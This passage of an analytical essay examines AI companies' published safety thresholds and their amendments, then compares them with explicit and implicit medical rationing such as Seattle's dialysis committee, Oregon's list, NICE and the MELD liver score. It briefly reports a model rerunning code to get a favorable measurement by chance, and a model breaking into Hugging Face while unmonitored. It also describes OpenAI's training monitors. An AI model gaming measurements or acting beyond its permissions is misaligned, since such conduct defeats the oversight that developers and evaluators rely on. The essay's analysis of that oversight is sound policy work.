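Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The capability threshold in the earlier invented example was a doubling of a novice's chance of succeeding at one stage of an attack. The interval easily includes a doubling, so even a careful trial that found no significant effect couldn't have shown that the models were below such a threshold.

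The AI models may have helped somewhat. People who had them did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the event and estimated that AI help multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

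A trial would need about 320 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had in their eight-week laboratory study. Anthropic's complaint that stronger models appear before such studies finish also applies here. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, and Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview six days later.

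Written tests are quicker than laboratory trials, but they give different results. Frontier models had already outperformed experts on questions about biology protocols, but in the trial, novices with access to such models completed no more of the virus work than novices without access. One tester could reasonably rely on the questions because they are up to date, and another on the trial because it involves actual laboratory work.

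### When every model passes

Easy tests, like the biology questions Karnofsky would start with, can show that a model is below a threshold only as long as models fail them.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges in one public test suite on each of ten attempts. Mythos Preview and the models immediately before it also beat the top human scores on all the tasks that Anthropic had used to show that its models couldn't yet automate AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that these tasks no longer show that a model is below the threshold. AISI has a similar problem with its shorter cyber tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without a limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

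A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, can also hide large differences between them. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were mostly saturated. After adding newer and harder benchmarks, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability and GPT-5.5 about three. New tests can therefore reveal some of these differences, at least until models master them too. AISI, for example, is building simulations with active defenders.

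In the meantime, Anthropic says, its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. Anthropic had this to go on:

- Its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the change to human research, but said that it couldn't publish the details.
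- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since research also needs computing power.
- One of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked the answers through, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

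Everyday use of the model settled the matter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing them. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures in support. In one, the model repeatedly reran the same code to get a favorable measurement by chance. The conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". A second tester who hadn't spent months inside the company couldn't repeat the assessment or dispute it on equal terms.

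### Acting when a crossing can't be ruled out

Supporters of thresholds have a good reply to these objections, which is to apply the safeguards whenever a company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic followed this rule with Opus 4. OpenAI handled Astra similarly before classifying it as Critical, and Help Net Security reports that this followed OpenAI's 2025 approach to biology. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. Testers who disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold may still agree that it could have, which is enough for the safeguards to apply.

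The price is false alarms. Take the invented 50% threshold again, and suppose the company must add safeguards unless the whole 95% interval is below 50%. With ten attempts, only a model that succeeds once or not at all is cleared. With 100 attempts, a model can succeed up to 39 times. The chance that the safeguards apply is then:

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | almost 0 |
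| 20% | 62% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 85% | 2% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% |

The rule flags nearly every model at the threshold. With ten attempts, it also flags most models that succeed only 20% of the time. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by paying for more attempts, which gives it a useful incentive to test more. But extra attempts won't help if the doubt comes from a saturated test or from a task that doesn't resemble the real danger.

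Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on what the safeguards cost. In the earlier figures for Plover, a filter costs $10 million and prevents $55 million of harm. If a model below the threshold would do no such harm, building the filter in time is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10/55, or 18%. But if the company has to delay Plover until December to build the filter, it also loses $60 million in sales, and the precaution costs more than it saves even if Plover is certain to cross the threshold. The rule therefore makes most sense for safeguards that are cheap or ready beforehand. It is harder to justify using the rule to delay a model for months unless the possible harm is much larger than Plover's.

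The rule also gives back much discretion to the tester, who has to decide how much doubt is too much. If the model fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the highest success rate the tester can't exclude is 8% at 80% confidence, 14% at 95% and 21% at 99%. Getting that rate below 1% at 95% confidence would take 299 failures in a row. A framework could set the confidence level and the maximum acceptable success rate in advance, which would make it much better.

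Deciding in advance which evidence can be used to rule out a crossing is harder. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra because the model had done well in preliminary cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed all of the company's research tests, but Anthropic still ruled out a crossing because of what its staff had seen in daily work. If Anthropic had accepted only test scores, it would have had to treat Mythos Preview as possibly over the threshold, and OpenAI might have cleared Astra if it had given its own staff's impressions as much weight as Anthropic did.

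## Whether published thresholds hold when they begin to bind

A company can set rules for how much doubt it will accept about a test and which evidence counts, then rewrite them a few months later. If the rules are easy to change, a published threshold may restrain the directors no more than their private judgement would. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their frameworks since 2023, and anyone can compare the dates of those changes with the release dates of the models that followed.

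The timing of an amendment proves little by itself. Suppose a company launches an important model every 60 days and amends its framework on random dates. About 23% of its amendments (14 in 60) will fall in the two weeks before a launch by chance. An amendment is more suspicious if it removes a requirement that the next model would have had to meet.

### A footnote eight days before Opus 4

Anthropic's third safety level includes a standard for protecting a model's files against theft. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated employees recruited or coerced by a foreign state. Anthropic's public list of versions shows that version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied this level.

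Suppose an engineer at Plover's company has a grudge and knows how to copy the model without setting off the alarms. The old wording required the company to protect Plover against her unless a foreign state was backing her, but the new wording dropped that requirement.

Anthropic explained that the weapons danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model. It argued that this is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters on nearly any request than from theft, and that few employees could steal the model's files anyway. The argument is decent if a thief keeps the files but weaker if the thief posts them online. In October 2024, Anthropic had also clarified which attackers the standard covered, so it could have made the argument then, seven months before the standard applied to anything.

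Seven weeks before Opus 4, version 2.1 tightened Anthropic's policy by adding a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also loosened the policy by dropping a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic was developing models at the level below. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because its thresholds didn't fall into neat levels. But Opus 4 was about to reach the third level, and the promise would have required tests for the fourth.

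### The pledge to pause

Anthropic summarized the same 2025 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't. Anthropic said it timed the rewrite so that it could restructure the policy before reaching levels where it might be unable to provide the required safeguards alone.

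Anthropic's further reason in the new policy is that the total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

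- It has, or will soon have, a model past its automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until it matches their overall protection.

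Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to continue is strongest. The second promise also becomes harder to trigger as more companies catch up. If Anthropic thought each of four rivals had an independent 90% chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four had them would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which few people would call strong evidence.

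Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it did so in November. But because these pauses are optional, outsiders cannot enforce them. The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by citing the dangers of rival models. If it relies heavily on that argument, its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report.

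### Clarifying a threshold

The April clarification also concerned the automated research threshold, which version 3.0 described as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading. Five days later it published the Mythos Preview system card, in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive.

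That estimate would have put the model over the threshold under the reading Anthropic had just excluded. Anthropic said it hadn't significantly changed the substance, and the original words do fit its reading better. But anyone who had understood the threshold the other way learned of the mistake less than a week before the difference mattered.

In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It now says the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, leaving the rate of progress unchanged, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

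### The missing risk discussion

A company can also keep the text unchanged and interpret it generously. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong forum post, makes two accusations under version 3.0.

Whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the risks. It published this discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April, but by then many of its launch partners had been using the model for several weeks.

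One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for members of the public, who still couldn't use the model in April. Others pointed out that Anthropic cited this clause in its system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. If the April release to selected organisations counted as public, it is hard to see why the earlier release to selected organisations didn't. The first commenter suspected that Anthropic had copied the paragraph from an earlier card, or drafted it while still planning a general release.

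The second accusation concerns internal use. Once Anthropic determined that a model used by its staff posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a similar discussion. It published 42 days after internal use began, but the policy set no deadline for making the determination. Anthropic was therefore on time if it made the determination on 9 March or later, and the clause did not require it to publish anything if it never made one. Anthropic called the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the difference was significant.

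The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke the first requirement and that the second is unclear, which seems fair. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly. On 26 May it revised the rules on these discussions, but the text in force since July still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination. A company could therefore still delay its duty to publish by putting off the determination.

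Anthropic has reported smaller lapses itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety buffer its policy mentioned. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, extending the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the three-month interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

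### OpenAI's competitor clause

On 15 April, a day before OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the clause that lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's careless release. OpenAI says it would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
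- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the last condition allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95 of every 100 misuse attempts and a rival released a similar model whose filter stopped 50, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 51. The third condition might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had been met. The second condition is the easiest for outsiders to enforce, and OpenAI isn't known to have announced any such adjustment.

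Fortune (2025) reported a larger change in the same revision. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing one rated "high" with appropriate safeguards. Part of the difference is in the labels, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe the model's capability before them. OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into usage rules and monitoring. It made the framework stricter by requiring separate reports on whether safeguards work.

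The timing mattered less than it appears to, since OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High. The first model OpenAI treated as High, ChatGPT agent, came three months later.

### The August rewrite

OpenAI's next revision has the most suspicious timing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, eleven days after OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might be Critical. Until then, the safeguards for a Critical model had been theoretical, as Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* noted.

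The changes OpenAI described made its procedures stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "evolving" its framework to cover training and internal work more fully. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

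OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. The company had a strong reason to accept the extra computing. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without monitoring because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

The threshold accounts for only part of the pauses that summer. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. The Astra finding led OpenAI to pause some work on that model, and a significant number of those jobs were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

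OpenAI also kept using the old levels during the rewrite, first for Astra and then for GPT-6 Cyber, so the rewrite has not so far exempted any model from the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical on 5 November and released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

The people who apply the framework changed too. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Both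 sides agree that separate leaders now handle cyber and biological risks. OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

It is hard to judge whether the reported change weakens the framework. Without a dedicated head, nobody may be looking at how the risks combine, but specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner than a central team would. OpenAI announced its Astra finding about a week after the change, so the process for raising an alarm was evidently still working.

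### Promises that held

Developers have kept some of the promises that came to apply to real models. Anthropic built the filters its third level required and applied them to Opus 4. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. OpenAI also kept a promise when it paused work on Astra.

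These cases fit Kydland and Prescott's account well. Anthropic says it met its third level "at reasonable costs", and it withdrew the pledge to pause before it could become very expensive. Anthropic argues that the stronger safeguards were impossible for one company, and it may be right. But a company that keeps its promises only when they are inexpensive would have behaved the same way, and outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is correct.

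The Future of Life Institute, an independent grader, found that four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Its evidence ran only to 3 June 2026, so the finding doesn't take account of OpenAI's tougher monitoring in August. GovAI said the net effect of Anthropic's rewrite would depend on how Anthropic implemented it and how other companies reacted. Graders who mark a company down for weakening a pledge also have to avoid rewarding rivals that never made one.

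Nobody could have made these comparisons with an internal manual. From the public versions, anyone can put together a table like this:

| Date | Amendment | Direction | Next notable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic adds a weapons threshold and drops its promise of early tests | Both | Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adds the competitor clause and safeguard reports | Both | o3 and o4-mini, the next day |
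| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Opus 4, eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pledge to pause and adds Risk Reports | Both | Internal use of Mythos Preview, the same day |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic excludes one reading of its research threshold | Looser, or only clearer | Limited release of Mythos Preview, five days later |
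| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | Fable 5, six weeks later |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel weapons | Looser, or only clearer | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two weeks later |

Anthropic posts marked-up copies of its smaller revisions, which makes changes easier to find. It lists none for the complete rewrite of February 2026, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves. Marked-up copies also can't show a change in how the company interprets "significant" or "public deployment".

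### What makes a revision expensive

In the first Plover example, releasing the model in June without a filter was worth $15 million more than waiting until December. If the directors can amend the framework in an afternoon and lose perhaps $2 million from bad publicity, they will amend it. Having to state their reasons won't stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons, several of them good, for all the amendments in the table. Stated reasons mainly help outsiders object and notice when the next amendment contradicts the last.

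A notice period is more effective. Suppose a looser rule takes effect only after three months, and Plover's potential sales fall by $10 million for each month of delay. If the directors amend the framework in June, they can release Plover without a filter in September. That is worth $10 million (70 − 60), while waiting until December and releasing it with the filter is worth $25 million, so they no longer gain anything by amending. In this example, any notice period longer than six weeks would be enough. If sales were ten times as large, it would have to be longer than about five and a half months.

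Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. If it had to give 90 days' notice, the exclusion of insiders would have taken effect on 12 August 2025, and Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 under the old wording or wait. The pledge to pause would have stayed in force until 25 May 2026, including during the limited release of Mythos Preview. Stricter rules shouldn't have to wait, but someone would have to decide which changes are stricter, and three of the amendments in the table tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others.

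A body with no stake in sales could do that job, and could also have the power to refuse consent to policy changes. Anthropic's trust is close to such a body, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy itself. A power to refuse would constrain the directors more than having to explain their changes, if the trust occasionally used it.

A legal duty further discourages a company from changing its threshold if the company can't amend that duty. This is true of the European duty to reduce systemic risks but not of California's law. California also allows 30 days for publishing a change, so Plover could be on sale for a month before anyone could read the reasons for the change. Of the four features, companies have consistently supplied only stated reasons, which are also the easiest to provide.

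## Open criteria and hidden choices in medical rationing

Doctors and health officials have argued over published rules and private judgement since the early 1960s, and some of their systems have run long enough for researchers to measure the results. The economist Alan Williams defined rationing as denying people, or not offering them, care that they want and that everyone agrees would do them some good. Maynard (1998), in *Our Certain Fate*, uses this definition and argues that rationing can't be avoided, because money spent on one patient can't be spent on another.

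The dispute is therefore about how to ration. In explicit rationing, written criteria apply to everyone. In implicit rationing, a doctor or committee short of beds or money decides patient by patient, and may tell the patient only that a treatment "isn't suitable".

### Seven anonymous people in Seattle

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that an artificial kidney could clean the blood repeatedly. Until then, permanent kidney failure killed people within weeks. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to Sanford in *What Scribner Wrought*.

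Scribner (2002) recalled that two committees chose the patients. Doctors on the first decided who was medically and psychiatrically suitable. The second consisted of seven anonymous citizens: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) made this committee famous in *Life* magazine.

The seven did have a few fixed rules. They excluded children and anyone over 45 on the doctors' advice, and people from outside Washington State because its taxpayers had paid for the research. For everyone else they listed factors to consider, including age, sex, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and emotional stability, but they didn't decide how much each should count. They also seriously discussed drawing straws.

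An unweighted list can support almost any choice. In one meeting that Alexander describes, the members had two places and five candidates. The housewife pointed to the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and the labour leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. They picked the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. (Alexander pieced the dialogue together from the members' memories, so the wording is approximate.)

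A candidate's chances also depended on who else was dying that month. Alexander concluded that an applicant had the best chance if he had many children and little money, and fell ill when he had few competitors.

The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* (1991) reports that doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being selected. John Darrah, the minister, said the members had never been aware of a bias but that, given who they were, they would of course tend that way. They also bent their fixed rules. In 1963 a man they had rejected as too old came to a meeting with his lawyer, and they were so shaken that they let him in.

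The centre also expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, which most families didn't have. The National Academies found that before 1973 American dialysis patients were disproportionately white, middle-class, well-educated men. Most of them had never come before the seven-member Seattle committee, so money, referrals and medical screening must have accounted for much of the selection.

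In 1968 the law professor Jesse Dukeminier and the doctor David Sanders attacked the method as an "ethical muddle". They thought the members were judging people by suburban middle-class values, which would put a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau at a disadvantage in Seattle. Sanford recounts that they accepted broad discretion while dialysis was experimental, but wanted an open and fair procedure once it worked. They didn't claim to know the best procedure, but they preferred any of the alternatives they had considered to comparing the social worth of whoever had applied.

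### Why societies hide the choice

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt explained the secrecy in *Tragic Choices* (1978) by separating two kinds of decision. A first-order choice sets how much of a scarce resource there will be, such as the number of kidney machines, and a second-order choice determines who gets it. A society that calls life priceless but pays for only nine places has limited what it will spend to save a life, and choosing who gets the nine places makes that limit hard to ignore.

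Every open criterion offends somebody's values. Writing in Time during the 2020 pandemic, Bobbitt pointed out that a lottery ignores what doctors know about each patient's prospects, that "first come, first served" penalises people without a doctor or insurance, and that saving the most years of life puts old people last. Societies therefore tend to disguise the choice, or to change methods once the damage from the current one becomes too obvious. According to the Kirkus review, *Tragic Choices* finds fault with markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom.

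The history of dialysis fits this pattern quite well. After the *Life* article, people in Seattle raised money for more machines, and the committee stopped selecting patients in 1971. A year later Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance for the elderly, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. Openly choosing which patients to treat had become unbearable, so politicians made that second-order choice unnecessary by changing the first-order choice of how much treatment to provide.

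Sanford reports that the programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007. Its cost is a main reason Congress has never covered another disease in the same way. People with other fatal illnesses went without similar coverage, although no committee had to reject them.

Britain still made the second-order choice of who would receive treatment, but hid it. *Governing the allocation of scarce resources* (Chinitz, 2014) describes how British doctors subtly denied dialysis to patients over 65. Seattle's age limit was much harsher, but a rejected patient could learn of it and bring a lawyer. A British pensioner whose doctor said that nothing could be done had no stated rule to contest.

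Bobbitt doesn't recommend hiding these choices, because he counts honesty as no less important than efficiency or equality and expects data to expose them anyway. But he also notes that in 2020 two hospitals, one in New Jersey and one in New York, withdrew their rules for rationing care when the public saw them. Ventilators were still scarce, so the choice fell to individual doctors, who each have a duty to their own patients and can't see the overall situation.

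### Doyal against Mechanic and Coast

The best-known exchange on the question took place in the *British Medical Journal* in the 1990s. Len Doyal, a medical ethicist, argued in 1997 that explicit criteria are essential for "the moral management of health care", as Maynard quotes him. People with equal needs should have an equal chance of treatment. If nobody states the criteria, nobody can check whether this happens, and a doctor's prejudices can pass for clinical judgement. Citizens who pay for a health service also can't debate or vote on principles they have never seen.

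Mechanic (1995), in *Dilemmas in rationing health care services*, defended implicit rationing. Patients with the same diagnosis differ in how ill they are, what they fear and what they want, and doctors can take these differences into account in a way that a fixed list doesn't allow. Medical knowledge also changes faster than officials can revise criteria. Publishing a refusal gives every group it disadvantages a decision to campaign against, so the best-organised lobby may win. Mechanic accepted open decisions about overall budgets but wanted doctors to have discretion at the bedside within those budgets.

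Joanna Coast, a health economist who argued against Doyal in the same issue, added that openness can hurt people. A patient who thinks nothing can be done may suffer less than one who knows a treatment exists but the health service won't pay for it. Citizens who help draw up the criteria may be distressed at having denied someone care.

Coast's first point is true of some patients, but the comfort lasts only as long as they don't find out. People with a medical friend or a good lawyer are the most likely to find out and challenge the decision, which brings back the advantage of social standing that Seattle's critics complained of. Mechanic's point about flexibility is harder to answer. It depends on whether doctors use their freedom to respond to need, and hidden decisions leave little evidence of how they use it.

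Both sides also made predictions about what would happen if somebody published the criteria, and several governments have done so.

### Oregon's ranked list

In 1989 Oregon's legislature decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, to everyone below the poverty line. To pay for this, the state would rank treatments by priority and cover only those above a cut-off. The state's commission published a first draft in May 1990 that ranked some 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, essentially by each treatment's cost divided by its benefit. The benefit was the average gain in quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1, times the number of years it lasted.

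David Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, showed what went wrong:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain × years | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 | about $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 × 48 = 34 | about $118 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 × 48 = 47 | about $123 |

Before rounding, capping a tooth ranked just ahead of surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman within hours. The division was correct, since the state could cap more than a hundred teeth for the price of one operation, and those small benefits add up. But the formula did not account for the strong duty most people feel to rescue someone who is about to die.

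Because the list was public, Oregonians noticed at once. The commission dropped the strict formula, grouped treatments into 17 broad categories with life-saving ones near the top, and moved items by hand. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying its quality-of-life survey undervalued the lives of disabled people. The state changed the method again and started the plan in February 1994, covering 565 of the 696 lines on the list.

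The list rationed much less than its supporters and critics had expected. Jonathan Oberlander, Theodore Marmor and Lawrence Jacobs (2001), in *Rationing Medical Care*, reported that it saved about 2% of the programme's costs in its first five years. The covered package was in some ways more generous than the old one, and doctors could often get an uncovered treatment paid for, for example by recording a related condition that was on the list. The share of Oregonians without insurance fell from about 18% to 11%, but mostly because the state had found new money. The state seems to have refused little because it had to say publicly what it would refuse. This supports Doyal's position if the extra care was worthwhile, and Mechanic's if the aim was to control costs.

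### NICE and the price of a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which new treatments to buy. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. A drug that gives a patient two more years at 70% of full health adds 1.4 QALYs. If it costs £35,000 more than the existing treatment, the extra cost is £35,000 ÷ 1.4 = £25,000 per QALY.

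For about two decades, NICE normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and asked for additional reasons between £20,000 and £30,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States. The change was due to take effect in April 2026.

NICE has followed its range loosely. Helen Dakin and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, found that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of decisions. But the chance of approval fell gradually as cost per QALY rose, and a treatment at £40,000 per QALY, well above the published range, still had an even chance of approval.

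Some exceptions are public. Since 2022 NICE has multiplied the QALYs of patients with the most severe conditions by up to 1.7, which in practice raises a limit of £30,000 to as much as £51,000. Other exceptions came from politicians. In 2011 the government set up a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet assessed. Cancer patients and drug companies were well organised, much as Mechanic had feared. The fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined the 47 uses of drugs that it was paying for in early 2015 and found evidence of longer survival for only 18 of them, with a typical gain of about three months.

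Publishing a threshold has also let critics show that it may be too high. Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the health service produces a QALY for about £13,000 through its ordinary work. At that rate, spending £30,000 on a new drug to gain one QALY displaces about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere (30,000 ÷ 13,000). Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2024) estimated that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced 3.75 million QALYs, and that the same money would have produced 5 million in existing services. These estimates depend on how well researchers can measure what the health service stops doing when money is short. If they are roughly right, raising the threshold in 2025 made the mistake worse, and the patients who lose out cannot be identified.

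### A formula for livers

American rules for donated organs are public, and an opinion article in America, a Catholic magazine, contrasts them with the rationing that many hospitals practise without patients knowing. Until 2002, a patient's place in the queue for a liver depended partly on waiting time and on whether the hospital had put the patient in intensive care. In February 2002 the transplant network adopted the MELD score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months:

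score = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. All three come from blood tests. The patient with the highest score generally goes first.

The old system had been easy to exploit. Jason Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that once intensive care no longer counted towards priority, hospitals put fewer liver transplant candidates there, and the drop was steepest where several transplant centres competed. Apparently hospitals had been putting some patients in intensive care to improve their place in the queue.

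Cynthia Moylan and colleagues (2008) compared fairness before and after the change. Under the old system, Black patients had 1.51 times the odds of white patients of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant. Under the score, the ratio was 0.96, which is no detectable difference. The ratio for women compared with men rose from 1.08 to 1.30, partly because the formula uses creatinine. Women usually have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which gives them a lower score than men with equally bad kidneys.

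A comparison of two periods can't prove that the score caused these changes, since other things changed too. But the creatinine problem was visible to anyone who read the formula, and in 2023, after 21 years, the network adopted a version that gives women 1.33 extra points. A group of doctors with the same unwritten bias might have taken longer to correct it, and they would have had no coefficient to change.

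### Cheating the score and skipping the list

A formula also shows a dishonest doctor exactly which number to change. Take a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2. The score is

4.15 + 4.54 + 1.74 + 6.43 = 16.9, which rounds to 17.

The rules set creatinine to 4 for anyone on regular dialysis. If the doctor falsely reports that the patient is on dialysis, the third term becomes 13.27 and the score rises to 28, which puts the patient ahead of every honestly scored patient between 18 and 27.

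In 2012 investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, had reported false data, including dialysis that never took place, to move patients up the waiting list for liver transplants. An official review of the country's 24 liver transplant programmes found serious violations at four. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. It was already falling before the scandal, so public mistrust explains only part of the drop.

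A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, and a higher court upheld the verdict two years later. Nobody could prove that he had meant other patients to die, and false reporting wasn't a specific crime when he did it. German law has punished it since 2013 with up to two years in prison. The published rule created an incentive for the fraud, but it also let auditors prove the fraud by comparing each reported value with the patient's records. If a doctor in Seattle had described his patient as a pillar of the church, nobody would have audited the claim.

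In the United States, the problem is now that officials bypass the organ waiting list. *Organ Transplant System "in Chaos" as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, a New York Times investigation from February 2025, found that the organisations that collect organs had skipped patients on the list in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors the previous year, about six times as often as a few years before. The skipped patients usually didn't know. The rules allow organisations to skip patients when an organ might otherwise go to waste, which is reasonable because a kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another declines it. But each organisation judges for itself when an organ is at risk, and some had let a favoured hospital pick any patient it liked. The exception has become common enough to form a second system with implicit criteria, alongside the explicit criteria of the list.

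### Four conditions for a fair procedure

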